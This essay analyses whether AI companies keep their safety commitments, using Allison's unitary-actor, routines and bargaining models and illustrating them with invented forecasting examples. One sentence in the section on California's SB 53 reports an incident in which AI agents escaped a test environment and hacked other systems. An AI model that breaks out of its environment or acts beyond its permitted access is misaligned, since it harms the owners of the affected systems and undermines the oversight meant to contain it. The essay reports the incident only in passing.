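# Predicting whether AI companies keep their safety commitments: one actor, routines or internal factions

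## What AI companies have promised and how a promise can fail

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 2023 they have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, protect the models from theft and hold back any model they cannot make safe. For most of that time, no law required any of this. The companies have kept some of these promises, been late with others, and rewritten or withdrawn a few before having to give anything up to keep them.

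Political scientists explain what governments and other large organisations do in three main ways. One treats the organisation as a single actor weighing advantages and disadvantages, another as a collection of departments following routines, and a third as factions that bargain with one another. No published study seems to have compared how well the three explain the behaviour of AI companies, so any judgement about which one best explains a particular case is an interpretation made after the event. Forecasting whether a company will keep a promise also requires knowing what it promised and what would count as breaking that promise.

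### Three layers of promise

The earliest of these promises date from 21 July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

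The eight commitments appear in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The signers promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack new models in search of flaws, a practice called red-teaming
- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run
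- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks
- publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests
- prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

An outsider can check some of these commitments, such as the one to publish reports on new models. It is much harder to show that a company failed to "prioritise" a field of research, which makes it difficult for researchers to score the companies on how well they kept their commitments. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model on the market in July 2023. None of the eight obliges a company to hold back a dangerous model. The signers meant the commitments to last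 until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

The second layer, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, goes further. The British and South Korean governments announced these commitments on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signers, including the original seven companies from the White House commitments, xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to explain in it when a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below that point.

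The signers also left themselves room to change course. In the full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they note that the science is still developing and that their approaches "may evolve", in which case they will publicly explain the change and their reasons. That clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments, including the fourth, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy.

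The third layer is the safety frameworks. A voluntary safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September, calling it a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve include ten of the sixteen original Seoul signers, and METR mentions similar documents from two more, IBM and Samsung. It doesn't list the other four original signers, which are Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. But METR gives IBM and Samsung only as examples, so those four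 may also have similar documents.

### Inside a safety framework

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve policies.

| Element | What the company sets out | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would pose a severe risk | 9 |
| Weight security | How it will keep the model from thieves | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will stop users misusing the model | 12 |
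| Halting release | When it will hold a model back | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How its tests will bring out everything the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will change the policy | 12 |

Every company explains how it may change its policy. Fewer say when they would stop. METR was also counting whether a clause exists, which is a different thing from how strict it is. The chipmaker NVIDIA gets its mark for halting development by mentioning mechanisms to pause "when necessary". G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, gets the same mark for a flat rule: if it can't reach the required level of security, it must pause further work on the model's capabilities. (The counts also predate the rewrite that Anthropic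 made to its policy in February 2026.)

The core of most frameworks is an if-then rule. For example, the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR excerpts applies such a rule to the danger that a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon.

OpenAI first sets a threshold. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background. Staff then test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, along with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

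If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development and protections against misuse before release. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, examines the evidence and, if it finds the protections too weak, recommends stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI is not supposed to release the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the model reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has at least specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

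The last step matters a good deal for forecasting because the chief executive, or someone they pick, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The advisory group only makes recommendations.

Such a rule can fail in several ways without anyone openly breaking it. Staff can test late or use weak tests. They can judge that a model falls just short of the threshold, or leadership can decide that imperfect safeguards are good enough. An outsider usually sees only what the company publishes about these judgements and can seldom show that one of them was wrong.

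Some rules leave less to judgement. Under the framework METR examined, xAI releases a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone could check both rules against published scores, although the MASK limit is lenient. The same framework also describes procedures that xAI "may" use, and xAI could skip these without breaking a commitment.

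### The right to amend

The companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them, though their procedures differ. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log the differences. OpenAI sends proposed changes through its advisory group and then through its ordinary decision process. Microsoft reviews its framework every six months and acknowledges that scientific advances may make existing requirements unnecessary. Magic, a small coding company, says it may raise its thresholds over time with its board's approval.

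Companies do use their right to amend their policies. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Amendments can tighten a policy or loosen it, so a count of revisions is of little use without reading them. Version 3.2 let the trustees request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, while version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one security standard had to protect against (Anthropic 2026).

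### What the law now requires

Since the start of 2026, the frameworks have no longer been purely voluntary. California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). A large frontier developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature.

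The company still decides most of what goes into the framework. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The company can also change the framework, though it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to keep a promise but can still revise it easily, so those under pressure would probably make more revisions.

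Another gap is that the legal duty applies to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known policy. Anthropic states in version 3.4 of its RSP that the policy is voluntary and that the company addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Anthropic could therefore break a commitment in the RSP without breaking the law.

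SB 53 is also narrow by design. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. SB 53 did not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. California's attorney general and a state senator have also proposed a bill that would add "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

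The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it will do so. On paper, the Code is stricter than California's SB 53 about when a company must stop. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release, whereas signers of the Code, in METR's excerpts, agree to go ahead only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. They must also define at least one level of risk that the model has not yet reached, and keep a log of how and why they change their framework. The company still makes the first judgement of which risks are acceptable. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher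 (The Next Web, August 2026, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...").

### Five ways a promise can turn out

To compare forecasts with events, one has to sort the events. Five categories are enough, and an invented company can illustrate each.

- *Kept*: the company did what it promised by the time it promised. It pledges a safety report with every new model, and the report comes out on release day.
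- *Kept late*: it did the thing, but after the deadline. The report comes out five weeks after the model.
- *Missed*: the deadline passed and the company never delivered. A year on, there is still no report.
- *Revised away*: the company removed or weakened the promise before it had to honour it. A month before the release, it changes its policy so that only "major" models need a report, and decides that this one is not major.
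- *Not yet tested*: the condition never arose. The company pledges to stop training any model that can design a new virus, and none of its models can.

In its first year under the RSP, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, so it kept the promise slightly late. The company then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. A sensible rule is to judge each promise by the text in force on the day it fell due and to record later changes separately, so that a company can't improve its record just by moving its deadlines.

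A company should get no credit for a promise that has not yet been tested. A pledge to halt requires nothing of a company until there is something to halt, and the most dramatic promises in all three layers are of this kind. A company can also withdraw such a pledge before it is ever tested, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause.

People disagree about whether that breaks the promise. There is a good argument that it does. A conditional promise is worth something only because it will bind when the condition is met and keeping it hurts the company. If the company can withdraw the promise as the condition gets closer, then employees, governments and rivals had little to rely on. People who see a broken promise can also point to the companies' own language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the RSP as "a public commitment not to train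 or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

A company that amends its commitment can argue that the promise included the right to amend from the start. The Seoul signers wrote that right into their text, and all twelve companies in METR's count wrote it into theirs. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it always intended the RSP to be a living document. Companies can also argue that they were making rules for technology that did not exist yet, and that holding them to a rule that has turned out to be useless or harmful would make nobody safer. Anthropic similarly argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

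I don't think the definition can settle whether a promise that was revised away was kept or missed, so "revised away" needs its own category. Counting it as missed would make every amendment a breach, but counting it as kept would let a company escape any promise by editing it in time. An observer can record how close the condition was to being met when the company made the change, what reasons the company gave, and whether it replaced the old rule with anything comparably demanding. A company that rewrites a rule years before it could apply has a much better claim to be using its right to amend than one that does so in the week its safeguards are due.

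## Three models of how an organisation decides

Discussions of the three models usually start with *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) by Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. He published a shorter version as a journal article in 1969 and a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. He and Philip Zelikow revised the book in 1999.

The crisis began in October 1962, when an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy and a small group of advisers, the ExCom, spent a week considering what to do. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island. The Soviet Union later withdrew the missiles. Allison explains the choice of a blockade three times, each time with a different idea of what a government is.

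He draws a comparison with chess. Suppose someone can see the moves in a game but not who is making them. They would naturally guess that one player is trying to win. After several games, though, they might infer that separate organisations control different sets of pieces and move them by fixed routines. Or several people with different aims might share the pieces and bargain over each move, so a move could suit one of them even if it was bad for the side as a whole.

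### One actor with a goal

The unitary-actor model, which Allison called the rational policy model, treats a government as though it were one person. The unit of analysis is a choice by the whole nation. The nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences, and it picks the option whose consequences it ranks highest. Analysts explain an action by showing what goal it served. They infer the goal from the action, assuming that the nation must have had a goal that this action was the best way of reaching.

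In the missile crisis, the ExCom compared six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Castro, invasion, an air strike on the missile sites, and a blockade. Diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to finish the missiles. An air strike would have killed Soviet troops and might have provoked an attack on Berlin or Turkey. A blockade was firm but not immediately violent, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Any resulting clash would take place in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was far stronger. On these assumptions, the blockade was the best option available.

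Under the model, an AI company keeps a promise when doing so harms its interests less than breaking it would. Keeping the promise might delay a release, lose customers or use computing power for tests, while breaking it might lead to a fine, bad press, a tougher law or the loss of staff. If a competitor releases a strong model, a delay would hurt the company more, so it is less likely to keep a promise that requires one.

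The rule is useful only once we specify what the company wants. Some critics of voluntary safety policies answer that it wants money, because only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. Training frontier models takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and big investors can pay for. Those backers have to justify the spending to their own shareholders, so they would be foolish to put billions into a model that the company might refuse to release on ethical grounds when they could fund a less scrupulous competitor. A company that gives up profit for safety therefore loses the money and chips it needs to keep up. The companies that remain at the frontier, they argue, behave like profit-maximisers whatever their founders believe. Such companies may still do a good deal for safety, since customers like reliable products and a published safety policy can keep regulators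 away, but they will drop any promise that becomes expensive.

The argument's claim about survival is weak, because competition removes unprofitable behaviour only if it is fierce enough and has had enough time. A company with a popular product and more willing investors than it needs can afford to keep some promises that lose money, and investors may back a cautious company because they expect caution to pay in the long run. The argument is much stronger for a pledge to stop development than for a pledge to publish a report.

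A rival answer is that the company's single goal is a mission, such as making sure that powerful AI turns out well. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a "rushed reasonable developer" of this kind. The developer cares about safety as much as its critics do, but it might have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous for that competitor to catch up. It has to weigh the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe against the risk that, if it moves too slowly, someone else's does. Every precaution causes some delay, and one might slow all of the company's work by 20%, for example. The developer adopts the precautions that remove the most risk for the delay they cause, and stops when the next one's delay would outweigh its benefit.

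A company with either goal is likely to break expensive promises when competitors get close, so watching it under pressure won't show which goal it has. Its response to evidence of danger is a better test. If a company with a mission finds that its model is more dangerous than it thought, it should spend more on safeguards even if no outsider ever learns of the danger. A company that cares only about profit should do so only if it expects lawsuits, fines or unhappy customers. But outsiders rarely see what a company does about dangers it keeps to itself.

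### Departments with routines

In the organisational-process model, the unit of analysis is an output, meaning something a department produced by following its usual procedures. The analyst starts there rather than with what the government wanted. Allison assumes that a government is a loose alliance of departments, each responsible for a narrow set of problems, and that no department could coordinate hundreds of people without standard procedures. Leaders can choose among the things their departments already know how to do, and they can disturb the routines but not control them in detail.

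Explaining an output therefore means identifying the routine that produced it. Predicting one is simpler, because the best guide to what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Organisations learn slowly and change dramatically only after a major crisis.

Much of this came from research on business. Herbert Simon had argued that people lack the time, information and mental capacity to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality. In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March published a similar theory of the firm, describing it as a coalition of groups that never fully resolve their conflicting goals. The firm copes by dealing with one problem at a time, and it looks for solutions close to whatever has just gone wrong. Allison applied these ideas to governments, so using his model on an AI company returns them to business,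 where many of them began.

During the missile crisis, routines helped to rule out the main alternative to a blockade. Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first preferred a "surgical" air strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. They left the details to the Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro. Partly because it had classed the missiles as mobile, the Air Force drew up a much larger attack that might need 500 sorties and would also hit storage depots and airports. According to Allison, civilian experts found in the second week, after Kennedy had announced the blockade, that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, and the surgical strike became an option again.

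Disputes over who owned a task also caused delay. On 4 October officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but no plane brought back pictures until 14 October. The State Department pressed for a less risky method, while the Air Force and the CIA argued about whose pilots should fly.

The most important routines in an AI company are probably those between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose a company promises to publish a safety report with every model. If the report is on the release checklist, with a named owner and a rule that the model can't launch without it, it will probably come out on time. If a research team writes it in its spare time after the launch, it will probably be late, and later still when launches are closer together. If the policy team made the promise and never told the people who run releases, there may be no report at all, even though nobody decided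 to break the promise.

This makes the model most useful for small, repeated duties, especially when a company fails at something it could easily have done. Big, unusual promises, by contrast, can require work quite different from a department's normal duties, and Allison thought that departments rarely carry out such projects as designed. For example, a company may have pledged to halt training without any team ever having practised a halt.

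### Factions that bargain

In the bureaucratic-politics model, the unit of analysis is a political outcome, the result of bargaining among people at the top who share power but hold different jobs and want different things. They fight for what they think is right, as well as for their departments, their friends and their own careers. A person's job shapes their opinions, hence the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison adds that people bring "baggage" to a job, including earlier commitments and personal debts.

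Power in this model depends on formal authority, expertise and allies, on how skilfully and willingly people use these advantages, and on whether others believe they have them. To explain a decision, an analyst identifies the players, what each wanted and how strong each was, then shows how their struggle produced the result. Sometimes one side wins outright, but more often the result is one nobody intended.

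When Kennedy learned of the missiles on Tuesday 16 October, he favoured an air strike. By Wednesday evening, three of the people he trusted most had united behind a blockade. They were Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter and adviser. The military chiefs and the head of the CIA were among those who supported an air strike, but the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 had given the president reason to be wary of expert advice. Allison thought that who supported the air strike mattered more than how they argued for it. The Air Force's mistaken estimate also helped the blockade's supporters, so it is part of both the explanation based on routines and the one based on politics.

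In an AI company, a faction is a group of people who want the same outcome on an issue and can affect it, whether or not they have organised. Investors often have to apply pressure from outside, but they belong in the picture too. The main groups might look roughly like this:

| Group | What it often wants | What it can bargain with |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Control over the company's direction | Authority to hire, dismiss and set priorities |
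| Board | The company's stated purpose or its owners' interests | Power to remove the chief executive |
| Safety researchers | Time and computing power for tests | Evidence of danger and credibility with outsiders |
| Product teams | Fast and frequent releases | Revenue and knowledge of customers |
| Investors | A return on their money | The next round of funding |
| Staff who can leave | Varies from issue to issue | Resignation, perhaps to join a competitor |

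Redwood Research describes a bargain between a company's leaders and employees who care more about safety. Because the employees are valuable and could quit, the leaders agree to make changes up to some total cost and let the employees choose which. The employees know how the company works, so they can ask for measures that are effective and check whether they are carried out. If the pressure comes from poorly informed staff, regulators or the public, the company has a reason to choose whatever will satisfy them at the lowest cost. It might then keep a highly visible promise and let a more useful one lapse.

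Safety teams may also face a trade-off that Drezner (2000) describes in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*. He looks at "missionary" institutions, which governments build around an idea, and finds a trade-off between surviving and thriving. Keeping apart from other agencies helps these institutions survive. By analogy, a separate safety team could hold on to its purpose but have little say over releases, while a team that works among the product engineers would have more say but might gradually adopt their priorities.

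### Objections to the models

Krasner (1972), an early critic of Allison, objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that the bureaucratic account hides how much power a president has. The president appoints most of the other players, decides who gets a hearing and can dismiss people who disagree. Robert Kennedy had a role in the missile crisis because his brother relied on him, not because of his job. On 27 October, after the loss of an American plane, the ExCom decided to bomb an anti-aircraft base, and the president vetoed it. Krasner argued that departments make policy by themselves only when the president isn't paying attention. He also thought that the bureaucratic account excused leaders' failures by attributing them to a machine that nobody can hold responsible.

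Departments may still settle most questions, because leaders can attend to only a few things at a time. Officials can also disagree even when the leader appointed them, as Kennedy's advisers did. Krasner himself accepted that existing procedures limit how a government carries out a president's wishes.

His attack on "where you stand depends on where you sit" is harder to answer. McNamara opposed the air strike even though he ran the Pentagon. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, argued for it even though he had no department to defend. Over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defence wanted diplomacy and the secretary of state defended the military. Allison can explain all of this by the baggage people bring to their jobs, but then knowing someone's job is no longer enough to predict their opinion. In an AI company, job titles are probably a better guide to safety researchers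 than to executives, since many researchers choose safety work because of views they already hold. For executives, a forecaster would do better to look at what they have said and done.

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) concluded that all three models needed substantial reformulation, because their assumptions are often unclear and many of their predictions follow only loosely from those assumptions. The models of routines and of politics also overlap, since both can involve several people with conflicting goals and limited information and reasoning ability. A late safety report could therefore be evidence for either model. To tell which applied, one would need to know whether anyone senior had noticed the delay and argued about it.

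They also thought that Allison had made the unitary-actor model too simple to perform well. His version ignores uncertainty, treats each decision as a single event and leaves out how other actors will respond. Once those responses are included, it becomes risky to infer a goal from an action. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two AI companies would both rather spend three more months on testing than both release early. But each would do best by releasing early while the other waits, and worst by waiting while the other releases. Each company therefore gains by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and end up worse off than if both had waited. An observer who concluded that neither company cared about testing would be wrong.

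On routines, Bendor and Hammond showed that simple rules can produce unpredictable behaviour. In one of their examples, each number is multiplied by one minus itself and then by 3.7 to get the next. Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and so on, without ever settling down. Companies don't follow this equation, but they have many rules, some of which conflict, so an outsider who knows all of them may still not know which one the staff will apply.

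An organisation can also be more reliable than any of its parts. The US Navy had several teams work independently on a key component of its Polaris missile, to improve the odds that one would finish in time. Similarly, if three independent safety-testing teams each have a 50% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

Allison had admitted from the start that his propositions about organisations were only tendencies and that the political model was tentative. This admission helps defend the models as guides to what evidence to look for, but it does little to justify basing forecasts on them unless the forecaster first writes down exactly what each one implies. The 1999 edition renamed the organisational-process model, but Bernstein argues in a review of that edition, *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile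 Crisis*, that some of the conceptual problems remained.

For a young company led by its founders, Krasner's point about the power of the leader probably matters most. Founders choose most of their senior staff and often have a large say in who sits on the board, whereas a president inherits a civil service whose departments have their own allies in Congress. Founders also have fewer things to attend to. The unitary-actor model should therefore do fairly well on decisions that founders care about, such as whether to hold back a flagship model, as long as one looks at what the founders themselves want. Routines should matter more for things they seldom think about, such as the publication date of a technical report. Even there, the rule that tomorrow will resemble today is less helpful for a company that has released only a few models and doubled its staff since the last one.

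Krasner's argument applies less well to staff who can leave and are hard to replace. A president can replace a dismissed cabinet secretary, but a chief executive who loses fifty leading researchers may be unable to replace them, and they may take what they know to a competitor. These researchers' power doesn't depend on the founders' favour, so the bureaucratic-politics model is most likely to be useful when a broken promise would make many of them want to leave.

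## Turning each model into a forecast

Any of the three models can explain a broken promise afterwards, but a forecaster needs to know beforehand where their predictions differ. Suppose a company has promised to spend ten weeks testing each new flagship AI model before release. It did so last time, and it will soon finish another model.

### Where the models disagree

If the company acts as one decision-maker, compliance should fall as delay gets more expensive and as rivals catch up, and rise again if a new law increases the penalty for non-compliance. Who runs the safety team should make no difference. Outsiders can seldom quantify these costs, so the model is better for comparing situations than for predicting single cases. For example, it implies that the company is less likely to test for the full ten weeks just after a competitor's release than during a spring with no major releases.

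If routines determine what the company does, tests with an owner and a place on the release checklist will probably last the full ten weeks, even if a competitor is ahead. The company is likely to miss even easy promises if they lack an owner and a place on the checklist. This is the routines model's most distinctive prediction, because a company that weighed the consequences would keep an easy promise to avoid bad press.

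The factional model predicts that compliance will change when the people inside the company or their relative power change, even if costs, competitors and laws stay the same. Suppose the head of safety leaves in March, no competitor releases anything, and the company cuts the tests to four weeks by April. Of the three models, only the factional one would have predicted the cut.

| Situation | One actor | Routines | Factions |
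|---|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a strong model, but staff and procedures stay the same | Shorter tests | Ten weeks, as before | Ten weeks, as before |
| A promise costs almost nothing, but nobody owns it | Kept | Late or missed | No prediction, unless somebody cares about it |
| The head of safety loses power, but costs and rivals stay the same | Ten weeks, as before | Ten weeks, if the procedure survives | Shorter tests |

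The same event can fit more than one model. A threat of mass resignation is a move by a faction, but it could also harm the whole company, and a competitor's release may strengthen the product teams in internal arguments. If every cause can be counted under every model, the models all make the same forecast, so it is better to assign each cause to one model in advance. Pressure from competitors, customers and governments can belong to the unitary-actor model, while appointments, departures and staff revolts belong to the factional one. The division is somewhat artificial, since a chief executive who gives in to a revolt is also weighing the consequences for the company, but without it the models could not be tested against each other.

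### A formula for bargaining

The factional model needs the most work before it can produce a forecast, because someone has to say what happens when several groups pull in different directions. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has been building models for this since the 1980s. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, sets out the three numbers that his original model needs for each player:

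- *position* (x), the outcome the player is arguing for, which may differ from what the player privately wants
- *influence* (c), how well the player could persuade the others if everyone tried as hard as they could
- *salience* (s), how high a priority the issue is for the player

The simplest forecast from these numbers is an average of the positions in which players count for more if they have more influence and care more about the issue:

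forecast = Σ(c·s·x) / Σ(c·s)

Σ means "add up over all the players". For the invented company, 0 means that it releases the model with no delay and 100 means that it honours the full ten weeks. All the numbers below are made up.

| Player | Position (x) | Influence (c) | Salience (s) | Weight (c·s) | c·s·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product heads | 10 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 | 540 |
| Safety team | 90 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 1,800 |
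| Chief executive | 40 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Board | 70 | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 630 |
| Total | | | | 133 | 4,970 |

The forecast is 4,970 / 133, or 37.4, which means the company would test for a little under four of the ten weeks. The chief executive has the most influence but gives the issue only half their attention, so the product heads carry slightly more weight.

Suppose the safety team's leader resigns and the team's influence falls from 20 to 5. Its weight also falls to 5, the totals become 3,620 and 118, and the forecast drops to 30.7, or about three weeks. Nothing outside the company has changed. The team has lost three-quarters of its influence, but the forecast drops only slightly because the team had little weight to begin with.

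Another version of the formula uses the weighted median instead of the average. It orders the players by position and picks the one at whom the running total of weights passes half. Here that is the chief executive, at 40, both before and after the resignation, so the safety team's loss changes the forecast only if the forecaster uses the average. Krasner would probably prefer the median for a company with a strong founder. A forecaster has to choose between the two before seeing the result.

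In Bueno de Mesquita's original model, each player considers every other player in turn and decides whether to challenge them. A challenge is attractive if the challenger expects to win, given which third parties would help. A player who cares little about the issue tends to give in. One who cares a lot resists, and the odds of winning then depend on relative power. Players shift their positions, and the process repeats until further rounds no longer seem worthwhile. His newer model adds a fourth number for each player, measuring how much they would rather reach an agreement than hold firm, and leaves players unsure how tough their opponents are.

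### How well such models have done

The best-known figure supporting the original model is a success rate of about 90% in more than 1,700 cases. It comes from Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as an analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. Analysts there supplied the inputs for questions such as whether Italy's government would fall over wage indexing or what policy Egypt would adopt toward Israel. Bueno de Mesquita, who reports the figure, admits that its exact meaning is unclear because most of the published assessments don't include their method for measuring accuracy.

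Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out that the analysts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90% of the time, so the model would seem to add nothing. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green left out half of Feder's result. Feder distinguished between forecasts that were roughly on target and those that hit the bull's eye. The model's forecasts hit the bull's eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts' did, and the model was right when the two disagreed.

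That is a good answer to Green, but success rates have a more general problem. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) quotes an objection from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has tested how well experts predict political events. A weather forecaster can be right 90% of the time by predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix, and anyone can predict every war by predicting war all the time. Tetlock also suspected that the model might do no better than a simple average.

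Bueno de Mesquita answered by comparing his newer model with a forecast that nothing would change. He gave the model 1980 data on about 100 countries and had it predict how democratic each would be in every year up to 2008. The no-change forecast had smaller errors for the first ten years, and the model generally did better after that. This is encouraging for the model over long periods. But AI companies' promises usually fall due within months, and over short periods it may be hard to beat the assumption that things will stay much the same, which is also the core of the routines model.

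A larger test compared many models on the same decisions. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* calls such comparisons "exceptionally rare" in political science. Robert Thomson and his colleagues collected data on 66 legislative proposals in the European Union, covering 162 disputed issues, and published the results in 2006 as *The European Union Decides*. Many of the issues were routine, such as the wording of health warnings on tobacco. Experts placed the position of each member state, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue, and estimated how much each cared about it. The researchers then measured how far each model's prediction was from the actual decision.

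According to the summary in *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), models of informal bargaining were more accurate than "procedural" models, which work out the result from the voting rules and the order of moves. The most accurate model was the simple formula above, the average weighted by power and salience. Bueno de Mesquita's original model did only slightly better than the procedural ones. It had done well in a smaller test in 1994, but Schneider and colleagues attribute that to luck.

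Bueno de Mesquita later ran his newer model on the same 162 issues. These are the errors, in points on the 100-point scale, when every player gets equal influence:

| Forecast | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of opening positions | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Weighted median of opening positions | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| Original model | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| Newer model | 22.8 | 12.7 |

The newer model is about as accurate as the average, even though it lacked data on players' willingness to compromise. On nine other issues for which the model's author had that data, its mean error was 8.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the average. Nine issues are too few to settle much, especially since he ran the test himself. In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer got the best results from a bargaining model that included salience. Models that used the players' resources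 were less accurate on average.

An error of 22 points is large compared with the changes a forecaster would want to detect. In the invented company, the safety team's collapse moved the forecast by less than 7 points. The formula might help predict whether a company will honour most of a promise or very little of it, but it can't reliably measure the effect of one resignation.

The EU result may not carry over to AI companies. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén explain the success of averaging partly by a strong norm of consensus. Governments make concessions even to countries they could outvote, because they expect to need those countries' help later. A chief executive who can dismiss the head of safety has much less reason to compromise. The study also covered only proposals that reached a final decision, whereas many promises lapse without one. The procedural models that did badly were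 about formal voting rules, which have little to do with checklists and job descriptions, so their failure is no evidence against Allison's model of routines.

Bueno de Mesquita doesn't expect his models to work when market forces alone determine the outcome, which may sometimes be nearly true of competition between AI companies. He expects them to work less well when the same players deal with each other so often that they trade favours across issues, as colleagues in one company often do.

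### Bad inputs and hidden code

The numbers that go into these models are judgements. In the EU project they came from well-placed experts, many of whom had taken part in the negotiations. Slapin's *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* describes how the researchers asked them for both the players' positions and the outcome. Someone who knows how a dispute ended may remember the winner as more influential than it was, or the compromise as closer to what everyone wanted.

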